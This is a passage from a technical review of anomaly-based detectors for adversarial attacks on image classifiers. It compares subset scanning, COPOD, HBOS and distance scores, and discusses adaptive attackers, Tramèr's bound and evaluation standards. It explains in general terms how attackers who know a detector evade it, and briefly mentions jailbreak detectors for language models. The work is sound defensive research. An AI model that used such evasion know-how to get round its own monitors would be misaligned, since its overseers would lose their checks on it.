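Subset scanning is the method most similar to COPOD. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error* (Cintas, Speakman and colleagues, 2020) applied it to an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. The attacks targeted a separate classifier rather than the monitored autoencoder.

For each unit of one layer, the method computes a p-value p, which is COPOD's right-tail share with one added to both counts. COPOD would add up ln(1/p) over all units. Subset scanning instead looks for the group of units that is most surprising as a group. If N_α of the N units in a group have p-values below α, the group's score is

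N · KL(N_α/N, α), where KL(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

The score is zero if the share of small p-values is exactly α, as chance would predict, and it grows as the share rises above α. A layer has far too many groups to check one by one, but for a given α the best group is simply all the units with p-values below α. The share is then 1, and KL(1, α) equals ln(1/α). The whole search therefore reduces to sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and computing

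score = the largest value of k · ln(1/p₍ₖ₎) over all k,

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value.

Suppose five units have p-values of 0.001, 0.002, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The first unit gives a score of 6.9, the first two give 2 × ln 500 = 12.4, and the first three give 2.7. The scan therefore selects the first two units and scores the input at 12.4. COPOD's right-tail sum for the same input is 14.7.

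With the same p-values, the scan's score cannot exceed COPOD's right sum, because each of the k selected units has a p-value of at most p₍ₖ₎ and the terms that the scan leaves out are never negative. Any advantage of scanning must therefore come from leaving out noise.

Cintas and colleagues used 7,000 images as the reference set and tested on 1,500 clean and 1,500 successfully attacked images. The table gives the AUROC for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) at each convolutional layer. The HopSkipJump attack uses only the classifier's outputs. Results for the fast gradient sign method were close to those for the basic iterative method.

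| Layer | Clothing, basic iterative | Clothing, DeepFool | Clothing, HopSkipJump | Digits, basic iterative | Digits, DeepFool | Digits, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.859 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.686 | 0.515 | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.382 | 0.443 | 0.617 |
| 4 | 0.403 | 0.483 | 0.247 | 0.270 | 0.261 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 0.413 | 0.474 | 0.282 | 0.228 | 0.193 | 0.161 |
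| 6 | 0.342 | 0.483 | 0.331 | 0.259 | 0.285 | 0.255 |
| 7 | 0.594 | 0.506 | 0.691 | 0.693 | 0.848 | 0.882 |

The first layer was best, or tied for best, in every column, so choosing a layer depends less on knowing the attack than it did in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

In layers 4 to 6, attacked images mostly looked more normal than clean ones. Cintas and colleagues attribute the loss of detection to the autoencoder's compression, which maps an attacked image back to what the network expects. That would explain values near 0.5, but not one as low as 0.161. A more likely reason for the lowest values is that the p-values cover only the right tail. If an attack lowers activations in these layers, the p-values rise and the input looks more normal. COPOD's left sum could respond to such a change, which is a reason to keep both tails.

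### Why the first layer did so well

Black backgrounds probably explain much of the near-perfect results on digits. A first-layer unit that covers only black pixels outputs the same number for every clean image. If an attack brightens one of those pixels and the unit's output rises even slightly, no reference value is as high, and the p-value drops from 1 to 1/7,001. COPOD's right-tail term for this unit would rise from 0 to 8.9. The HBOS score would reflect the change only if the bins were narrow enough to separate the new value from the constant one.

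Photographs have few such constant regions, and the results on CIFAR-10 are weaker. Against the fast gradient sign method, the AUROC was 0.755 when each pixel changed by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.903 for a change of 0.15 and 0.971 for 0.20. A change of 0.10 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, whereas the altered panda differed from the original by about one step. On the clothing pictures, the AUROC was already 0.974 for a change of 0.01.

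The size of the attacks on digits is also uncertain. Cintas and colleagues give it as 0.01 per pixel, "over 100 steps", which could mean 0.01 in total or 0.01 at each step. A total change of 0.01 would rarely fool a classifier that was 99.2% accurate, yet they obtained 1,500 successful attacks. If each step could add 0.01, the total change was much larger and the attacks were easier to detect.

Detection also got worse when the autoencoder's training images included attacked ones. With 1% attacked images, the first layer's AUROC on clothing fell from 0.964 to 0.909, and with 9% it fell to 0.823.

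### Adding up all units or searching for a few

Cintas and colleagues also applied scanning to the autoencoder's reconstruction errors, the differences between each pixel and its reproduction. Scanning can therefore be compared with simply averaging the errors on the same images.

| Attack | Clothing, scan | Clothing, average | Digits, scan | Digits, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 0.698 | 0.641 | 0.998 | 0.751 |
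| Fast gradient sign method | 0.672 | 0.630 | 0.983 | 0.725 |
| DeepFool | 0.599 | 0.477 | 0.992 | 0.574 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.956 | 0.935 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

The scan outperformed the average every time, but the two methods differ in both how they treat the errors and whether they search for a group. The scan converts each error into a p-value before searching, while the average uses the raw errors, so a few pixels with large errors can dominate it. COPOD makes the same conversion without the search, so its sum might have captured much of the gain, but it would have to be tested on these errors to find out how much.

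In a normal input with d independent units, about α · d units have p-values below α, so the scan's score is roughly d · α · ln(1/α). This is largest at α = 1/e, or about 0.37. A scan over 2,048 units will therefore select about 750 of them in a normal input, although it is meant to find a small group. To prevent this, a setting in the algorithm discards all p-values above a cut-off. With a cut-off below 0.37, the scan usually selects every unit with a p-value below the cut-off, so its score is close to a count of extreme units.

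The next table compares the scan with COPOD's right sum for two hypothetical attacks on 2,048 independent, normally distributed units, with 10,000 reference inputs. The first attack pushes 20 units beyond every reference value. The second raises all units by 0.11 standard deviations, as in the earlier dilution example. Each number is the increase in the score, in standard deviations of the score on normal inputs. The scan's numbers are approximate.

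| Score | 20 extreme units | Small shift in every unit |
|---|---|---|
| COPOD's right sum | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Scan without a cut-off | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Scan with a cut-off of 0.05 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Scan with a cut-off of 0.01 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

A scan beats the plain sum only if the attack affects few units and the scan's cut-off is strict. With a loose cut-off, the scan does worse than the sum against both attacks. The right cut-off depends on how many units an attack will change, which the detector's builder doesn't know in advance. Running COPOD's sum alongside a count of units with p-values below 0.01 would cover attacks that change many units and attacks that change few, but the two tests would have to share the permitted false alarms.

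Correlation between units weakens the scan as well as COPOD's sum, because many units can then be extreme on the same normal input.

### Distance scores against six attacks

*Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques* (Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski, 2023) provides a fairer comparison because it tests several scores on the same pooled activations, which were the averages of each channel in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Each test used 1,000 attacked images and 1,000 normal ones.

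DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change to an input that alters its label. Projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method try to increase the classifier's error while keeping the change within a fixed limit. The Square attack tries random square patches without using gradients, and the one-pixel attack changes a single pixel.

The table gives the AUROC for three outlier scores and for low confidence, meaning a low probability for the predicted label. The last two rows give the results for natural outliers on the same network.

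| Input | Mahalanobis distance | Local outlier factor | Nearest-neighbour distance | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 0.862 | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.008 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.734 | 0.707 | 0.717 | 0.687 |
| Square | 0.787 | 0.767 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.651 | 0.635 | 0.703 | 0.808 |
| DeepFool | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.673 | 0.798 |
| One-pixel | 0.612 | 0.554 | 0.652 | 0.755 |
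| House numbers | 0.927 | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.923 |
| Unfamiliar objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.821 | 0.826 | 0.875 | 0.872 |

The three outlier scores detected both kinds of natural outlier better than they detected any attack except projected gradient descent. Good results on natural outliers are therefore a poor guide to how well the scores detect attacks, even with the same network and layer.

Walkowiak and colleagues give only the AUROC for attacks, but detection rates can be roughly estimated from it. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread on unattacked and attacked inputs, nearest-neighbour distance would detect about 83% of the projected gradient descent attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only about 19% of the Carlini–Wagner attacks and 14% of the one-pixel attacks.

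The confidence results help explain this pattern. An AUROC of 0.008 means that an image altered by projected gradient descent almost always received a more confident label than a normal image did. A ResNet chooses its label directly from weighted sums of the pooled activations, so the attack must have pushed the activation vector unusually far toward the wrong class. Distance scores can detect this shift. COPOD and HBOS probably could too, if it appears as unusually high values in the units that support the wrong label.

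DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks stop soon after the label changes. Their activation vectors probably lie between two classes, where the classifier is less confident, and each unit can have a moderate value. In that case, COPOD scores would be low. HBOS scores would rise only where a unit's histogram has a gap between the two classes, and ABOD with a single reference set might score the vector as central.

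Flagging unusually high confidence would have detected projected gradient descent attacks with an AUROC of 0.992, better than any of the three outlier scores. The same rule would have scored 0.192 against Carlini–Wagner attacks, so a one-sided test can seem excellent or useless depending on the attack.

Two features of the experiment limit how far these results generalise. Walkowiak and colleagues built the detectors from the classifier's own training images, which can make new normal images look unusual and may have lowered all the results. They also do not state how large the perturbations were, so their results cannot be compared with the near-chance results that Yun and colleagues reported for nearest-neighbour detectors.

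### Changing what the detector records

Walkowiak and colleagues also trained a small neural network to combine Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor and confidence. Its AUROC rose from 0.763 to 0.930 against the fast gradient sign method and from 0.819 to 0.880 against Carlini–Wagner attacks when they added four other feature extraction methods to the usual channel averages. One of the added methods records channel averages from several layers instead of only the last.

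These combined results are supervised, because the small network was trained on a random fifth of the images, including attacked ones. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues, which Walkowiak and colleagues included as a baseline, is also supervised. It reached 0.922 against the fast gradient sign method but only 0.527 against DeepFool, even though it had been trained on examples of the attack it was tested on.

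The one-pixel attack is the clearest example of why the place of measurement matters. It changes only one pixel of the image, but each layer mixes neighbouring pixels, and averaging a channel over the whole grid dilutes the change further. Esipov, Basov and Kletenkova (2025), in *Detection of L0-optimized attacks via anomaly scores distribution analysis*, looked for such attacks in the pixels themselves. They computed an anomaly score for every pixel and summarised the scores with statistics such as the maximum and the number of values more than seven standard deviations from the mean. They then used a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, to flag images with unusual statistics.

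On CIFAR-10, this method correctly classified 98.43% of images as normal or attacked. It was tested on the one-pixel attack and the Jacobian saliency map attack, which also changes few pixels. Accuracy and AUROC are not directly comparable, and Esipov and colleagues chose their statistics partly by how well they correlated with the attack labels. Even so, there is a large gap between 98% accuracy on pixels and an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.65 for the three outlier scores on averaged activations. This gap is a reason not to rely on averaged activations alone when attacks are expected to change only a few pixels.

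Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Securing IoT Vision Systems*, extended the channel averages in a different way. For a layer with 512 channels, their detector records 1,033 numbers per image:

- the mean and standard deviation of each channel (1,024 numbers)
- the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of all activations in the layer (4 numbers)
- the five largest singular values of the activations, which describe their dominant patterns (5 numbers)

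It then computes the Mahalanobis distance of these numbers from their mean on clean images. A second score compares each channel's mean and standard deviation with the averages for the predicted class. The detector standardizes the two scores and gives them equal weight.

The main attack was AdvGAN, a network that learns to generate perturbations. Wang and colleagues limited the change per pixel to between 0.05 and 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 reached 0.9937 with a ResNet50 and 0.9753 with a VGG16, another image classifier. On the VGG16, its AUROC was on average more than 0.15 higher than that of a detector based on nearest neighbours. Its AUROC also exceeded 0.95 against the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent.

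These results are strong given that training used no attacked images, but even the smallest limit, 0.05, allows a change of about 13 brightness steps. Wang and colleagues found that the choice of layers strongly affected performance. They assessed that choice on attacked images, so someone building a detector without such images might do worse.

Recording each channel's standard deviation could reveal changes that cancel out in the channel's average. This would be easy to add to HBOS or COPOD, since it requires only one more histogram or ranked list per channel. For the Mahalanobis version, Wang and colleagues estimate that a covariance matrix for 1,033 numbers needs 8 gigabytes, but 1,033² entries of 8 bytes each take only about 8.5 megabytes.

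### Models of the whole activation vector

Several older detectors model a layer's units together instead of one at a time. In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) modeled the layer before the output with mixture distributions and based the decision on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions that subset scanning also applies to p-values. A mixture can give each cluster its own component, so activations that fall between two clusters can count as unusual.

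ENAD, the detector in *Unity is strength* (2021), combines three scores computed from channel averages at several depths: Mahalanobis distance, a one-class support vector machine score, and local intrinsic dimensionality, which uses neighbour distances to estimate how many dimensions the data occupy around a point. The support vector machine receives whitened activations, so it also accounts for linear correlation. ENAD weights the scores with a logistic regression trained on labelled attacks, so its combined performance would not show how well any one score works alone.

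In the master's thesis *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, Rezaei (2026) tested a simpler statistic on Wide Residual Networks. A singular value decomposition of a layer's weights gives a set of directions and shows how strongly the layer responds to each. Rezaei projects an activation vector onto the directions with the weakest response and sums the squared values. The detector flags an input if this "tail energy" is too high.

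Tail energy helped to detect APGD, an automated form of projected gradient descent. It worked less well for the Square attack and for FAB, an attack that searches for a minimal change, because the tail energy of these attacks' images overlapped more with that of clean images. The results of Walkowiak and colleagues show the same pattern with different networks and scores. These two independent experiments suggest that attacks which push hard within a fixed limit are easier to detect than attacks that change as little as necessary.

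Another option is to train a network so that normal inputs form compact groups, and measure how far a new input falls from them. Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026), in *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, trained an autoencoder to map each CIFAR-10 class close to its own fixed centre. The outlier score is the squared distance to the nearest centre plus a weighted reconstruction error. If an input is not flagged, the classifier receives the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, which may no longer contain the perturbation.

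This defence stopped 79.34% of projected gradient descent attacks when the attacker did not know about it, and 30.28% when the attacker did. Both numbers include attacks that the detector missed but the reconstruction neutralised, so neither is a detection rate. An older defence that relied on reconstruction alone stopped 65.92% of attacks when the attacker did not know about it, so much of the 79.34% may come from reconstruction. Matsumura and colleagues also used attacked images to choose the alarm threshold, which makes the result more favourable than it would be with a threshold set on normal images.

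### Does modelling dependence help?

The natural way to test how much modelling dependence helps is to score the same activations twice, once with the full covariance matrix and once with only the variances. For normally distributed units, the variance-only score ranks inputs essentially as HBOS does, so it would also be a good substitute for HBOS. Neither Cintas and colleagues nor Walkowiak and colleagues made this comparison.

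The closest evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Walkowiak and colleagues, nearest-neighbour distance had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis distance against five of the six attacks, even though Mahalanobis distance uses the correlations within each class. Estimating a covariance matrix therefore brought no general advantage in that layer. Dependence between activations may still matter, because nearest-neighbour distance also compares whole vectors and can detect an unusual combination of ordinary values.

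Whether the covariance helps depends on the direction of the attack. Suppose 2,048 standardized, normally distributed units have a correlation of 0.05 between every pair, and an attack shifts each unit by 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows the average rise in the squared distance, measured in standard deviations of the squared distance on unattacked inputs.

| Direction of the shift | With the full covariance | With variances only |
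|---|---|---|
| Half of the units up, half down | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| All units up | 0.03 | 1.2 |

In the first row, the attack moves the units against their usual tendency to rise and fall together. Using the full covariance removes the shared variation that would otherwise hide this change, so the attack stands out more. In the second row, the attack resembles normal shared variation, so using the full covariance discounts it almost completely, and a score that ignores dependence would work better.

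Real attacks can fall into either category. In the last hidden layer, an attacked image's activation vector can end up well inside the wrong class's cluster, and it then breaks no relation between units that a covariance matrix could reveal. This may be one reason why Mahalanobis distance did not do better in the experiment by Walkowiak and colleagues. The balance could be different in earlier layers, where many attacked images remain closer to their true class.

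## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector?

Most of the detection results so far come from attacks aimed at the classifier alone. An attacker who also knows about the detector can search for an input that the classifier misclassifies and the detector scores as normal.

### Three levels of knowledge

Attackers can know more or less about the system they face:

- They do not know the model. They can only send it inputs and observe the outputs, or reuse attacks made on a similar model.
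- They know the model, including its weights, but know nothing about the detector.
- They know both the model and the detector.

Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, notes that the usual labels "white box" and "black box" describe only what an attacker knows about the classifier. An attack can therefore count as white-box even if it ignores the detector, as did most of the attacks that Walkowiak and colleagues used.

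An attacker might also know which score a detector uses but not its reference set. For HBOS, keeping the reference set secret gives little protection. If a bin holds 10% of normal inputs, an attacker with 10,000 similar inputs can estimate that share with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

### Why detection rates do not carry over

An attacker who knows the detector needs just one misleading input within the size limit to escape it, so a detection rate averaged over attacks that ignore the detector can overstate the protection it gives. Suppose an attacker has 20 altered versions of an image that all fool the classifier, and the detector flags each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It flags all 20 for 12% of images, so an attacker who can choose among them gets through for the other 88%. The detector's results on versions of the same image are not really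 independent, but an attacker can also compare far more than 20.

Rojas tested the same detectors with and without an attacker who knew about them. When the attacker ignored the detector, the Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues did best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When the attacker knew about the detector, the attack had a very high success rate against every detector on both datasets, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. On house numbers, a new detector based on several small networks stopped about 80% of attacks, while the others stopped almost none. No attack succeeded on handwritten digits. But the attack took only 20 steps from a single starting point, so a more thorough one might have done better.

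Earlier detectors failed in a similar way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of them, many built on statistical differences between normal and adversarial inputs, and all ten failed once attacks took them into account.

*Learning to Verify* contains the most relevant recent test for judging HBOS and COPOD. The test includes a "diagonal" Mahalanobis distance, the variance-only score that behaves much like HBOS on normally distributed units. Each attack targeted the detector's own score and could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps. The table compares this distance with the paper's own method, a second network that checks the classifier's label.

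| Dataset | Diagonal Mahalanobis, AUROC | Attacks it accepted | Second network, AUROC | Attacks it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 100.0% | 0.791 | 57.2% |
| House numbers | 0.162 | 97.0% | 0.808 | 56.9% |
| STL-10 (photographs of objects) | 0.118 | 99.7% | 0.799 | 51.3% |

Under the diagonal distance, the attacked images scored as more normal than real normal images. The second network did better because its training included attacks designed to fool it. Without this training, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010. Even with this training, the second network accepted 95.6% of attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attack limited the total size of the change instead of the change per pixel.

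### Tramèr's argument

Testing against an attacker who knows the detector is difficult, because a failed attack may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) offers a way to judge a detection claim without attacking the detector. Tramèr proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε could be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2.

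Here a "detector" means a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a normal image x at size ε if it labels x correctly without rejecting it, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within distance ε of x. The new classifier receives an input z that an attacker has moved at most ε/2 away from x. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If the detector does not reject z, output its label.
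2. If it does reject z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that it does not reject, and output the label of that input.

The search always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. Any input the search finds is also within ε/2 of z, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance, so any label it gives there is correct. The new classifier is therefore right on every image on which the detector is robust.

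Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits either 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one. When one digit of 000 flips, the receiver can restore the original message. When two flip, the receiver sees something like 110 and knows that an error occurred, but would wrongly correct it to 111.

The new classifier is far too slow to use because its second step searches a huge space of images for one that a neural network accepts, but it needs no additional training data. If a detection claim implies a classifier much better than any that researchers have built, either the detector contains an unnoticed breakthrough in classification or the claim is wrong.

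To apply this test, Tramèr converts published results into a lower bound on robust accuracy:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate + classification error).

Suppose a detector on CIFAR-10 wrongly flags 5% of normal images and misses 10% of attacks of size 8/255, and the classifier mislabels 5% of normal images. If the miss rate held against every attack of that size, robust accuracy would be at least 80%. That would imply a classifier with 80% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best comparable classifier in 2021 reached about 79%. A simple histogram score that caught 90% of all such attacks would therefore match the results of years of work on robust classification.

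Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best available. The results of Lee and colleagues imply a robust accuracy of at least 81% at 10/255, while the best classifier reached 59%. Another detector had been tested against an attack designed to defeat it, but its results still implied 56% robust accuracy in a setting where the best classifier reached 10%, so the attack was probably too weak.

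### What the argument does not show

The theorem does not prove that robust detection is impossible or that any particular claim is false. It also leaves open whether a very slow classifier could be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr doubts that it could, because current robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, they can reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images but not on new ones.

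The theorem also does not contradict measurements against fixed attacks. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. A detector may have caught 90% of the attacks in its test, but the argument makes it implausible that the same rate would hold against every attack of that size.

The factor of two also gives detection some advantage, since a detector can in principle handle changes twice as large as a classifier can. Methods with mathematical guarantees show the same relation. One classifier has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255, and a separately developed detector has 37% for changes up to 8/255.

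Finally, the proof needs a measure of perturbation size that obeys the triangle inequality. This excludes adversarial patches, where the attacker can change one small region of the image by any amount. Patch size is usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels covered, which does not obey the inequality. However, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that attacks designed against existing patch defences can substantially bypass them, although some defences held up relatively well.

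### Sixteen detectors against attacks that ignore them

Many outlier scores fail even when the attacker knows nothing about them. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 post-hoc detectors, which work with an already trained classifier to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The attacks targeted only the classifier. Projected gradient descent (PGD) and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) could change each pixel by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

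None of the 16 was HBOS, COPOD or ABOD. The table gives the AUROC for five of the 16. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the overall mean from the distance to the class mean, and energy summarises all of the classifier's raw outputs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.845 | 0.796 | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.492 |
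| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.858 | 0.952 | 0.733 | 0.651 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.692 | 0.858 | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.581 |
| Energy | 0.396 | 0.847 | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.638 |
| Low confidence | 0.436 | 0.869 | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 |

Against PGD on ImageNet, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 0.06. Most of them rely at least partly on the classifier's outputs, which this attack makes unusually confident. Against DeepFool on ImageNet, no detector exceeded 0.66.

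Lorenz and colleagues conclude that all 16 methods are inadequate and that only the two Mahalanobis methods partly detect attacks on ImageNet. They include FGSM among the detected attacks, but on FGSM the ordinary Mahalanobis distance was close to chance and the relative version did no better than energy. The near-perfect result of 0.9995 applies to only one combination of network and attack. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the same detector accepted 48% of PGD images. The table omits the paper's results for a smaller version of ImageNet and for a Swin transformer because they are identical to the last digit, which is almost certainly an error.

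Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of evaluation:

1. Use strong attacks with settings that do not weaken them. FGSM does not qualify, because it takes only one step.
2. Use larger models and more realistic images than a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, preferably ImageNet.
3. Explain how the detector would counter an attack on itself.
4. Test it against attacks designed to defeat it, until it fails.

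They want every out-of-distribution detector to pass through at least the first level, but they do not consider the fourth the ultimate goal. That is reasonable for a tool meant to notice unfamiliar objects, but a detector offered as protection against attackers needs the fourth level too.

### What follows for HBOS, COPOD and ABOD

No one seems to have tested these three scores against an attacker who knows about them, so we have to infer their weaknesses from their formulas and from similar methods.

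The HBOS score is constant within a bin, and the COPOD score is constant between neighbouring reference values, so both scores have zero slope almost everywhere. Many attacks follow slopes and would get no guidance from such a score. This can make a detector look robust in a test, but attackers can instead use a smooth approximation or a method that needs no slopes. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference relied on obscured slopes, and attacks designed for them got around all seven. Researchers later broke another thirteen defences. ABOD changes smoothly almost everywhere, so it lacks even this apparent protection.

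A detector that ignores dependence between units gives the attacker more room. For two normally distributed units with a correlation of 0.95, and with each detector's threshold set for 5% false alarms, Mahalanobis distance accepts a narrow ellipse with an area of about 5.9. HBOS with fine bins accepts a circle with an area of about 24, four times as large. The extra area consists of combinations that clean inputs almost never produce, such as one high and one low value. The difference can become much larger as the number of correlated units increases.

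COPOD limits how much any one unit can add to the score, so an attack could move a few units arbitrarily far without being detected. ABOD compares whole vectors, which restricts the combinations of values an attack can use, but with a single reference set it may treat points in the gaps between classes as normal.

Modelling dependence gives the attacker fewer options but does not necessarily stop the attack. Lee and colleagues' detector uses the full covariance matrix, but Rojas's attacks still bypassed it on three of four datasets.

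### Attackers who do not adapt

A detector that needs little computation can still be useful, because some attackers reuse published attacks without studying the defence. HBOS adds almost no computation to running a network. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) takes this view of detectors that search a language model's activations for signs of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to ignore its safety rules. It tests these detectors only on published prompts, to find out whether they cover known attacks before attackers adapt.

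The usefulness of such a detector depends on how many attackers adapt to it. If it catches 80% of attacks designed without regard to it and 2% of those designed to evade it, and half of the attackers adapt, it catches 41% overall. The share of attackers who adapt can rise once they notice that their usual methods fail. False alarms also remain a problem, because when attacks are rare, most alarms are false even with a good detector.

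Attackers who do not know the model may have to send it many similar inputs, and a detector can look for such series instead of judging each input alone. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an attack designed to avoid this kind of detection succeeded only by adding a lot of visible noise. The result from one attack can't establish the paper's claim that any other attack would have to do the same.

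### What a credible evaluation reports

A reader should be able to tell from an evaluation which attackers the detector can handle and how hard the testers tried to defeat it. Such an evaluation reports:

- What the attacker knows about the model and about the detector, with separate results for attacks that ignore the detector and attacks that target its score.
- The size limit for each attack, a check that every attacked input respects it, and the share of attacks that fooled the classifier. *Learning to Verify* reports all three.
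- Results for strong attacks, including some that use no slopes. Six of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined were already much less effective than their developers believed against a stronger attack that ignored them.
- Detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates, such as 5% and 1%, with thresholds set on separate normal inputs. An AUROC alone is not enough to apply Tramèr's bound.
- Robust accuracy with detection, next to that of the best classifier at half the size limit.
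- Results on more than handwritten digits, and for more than one way of limiting the change.
- A test with very large changes, which should defeat any detector. Tramèr describes one that seemed to withstand changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could simply replace one digit with another, so the result showed that the attack was weak.
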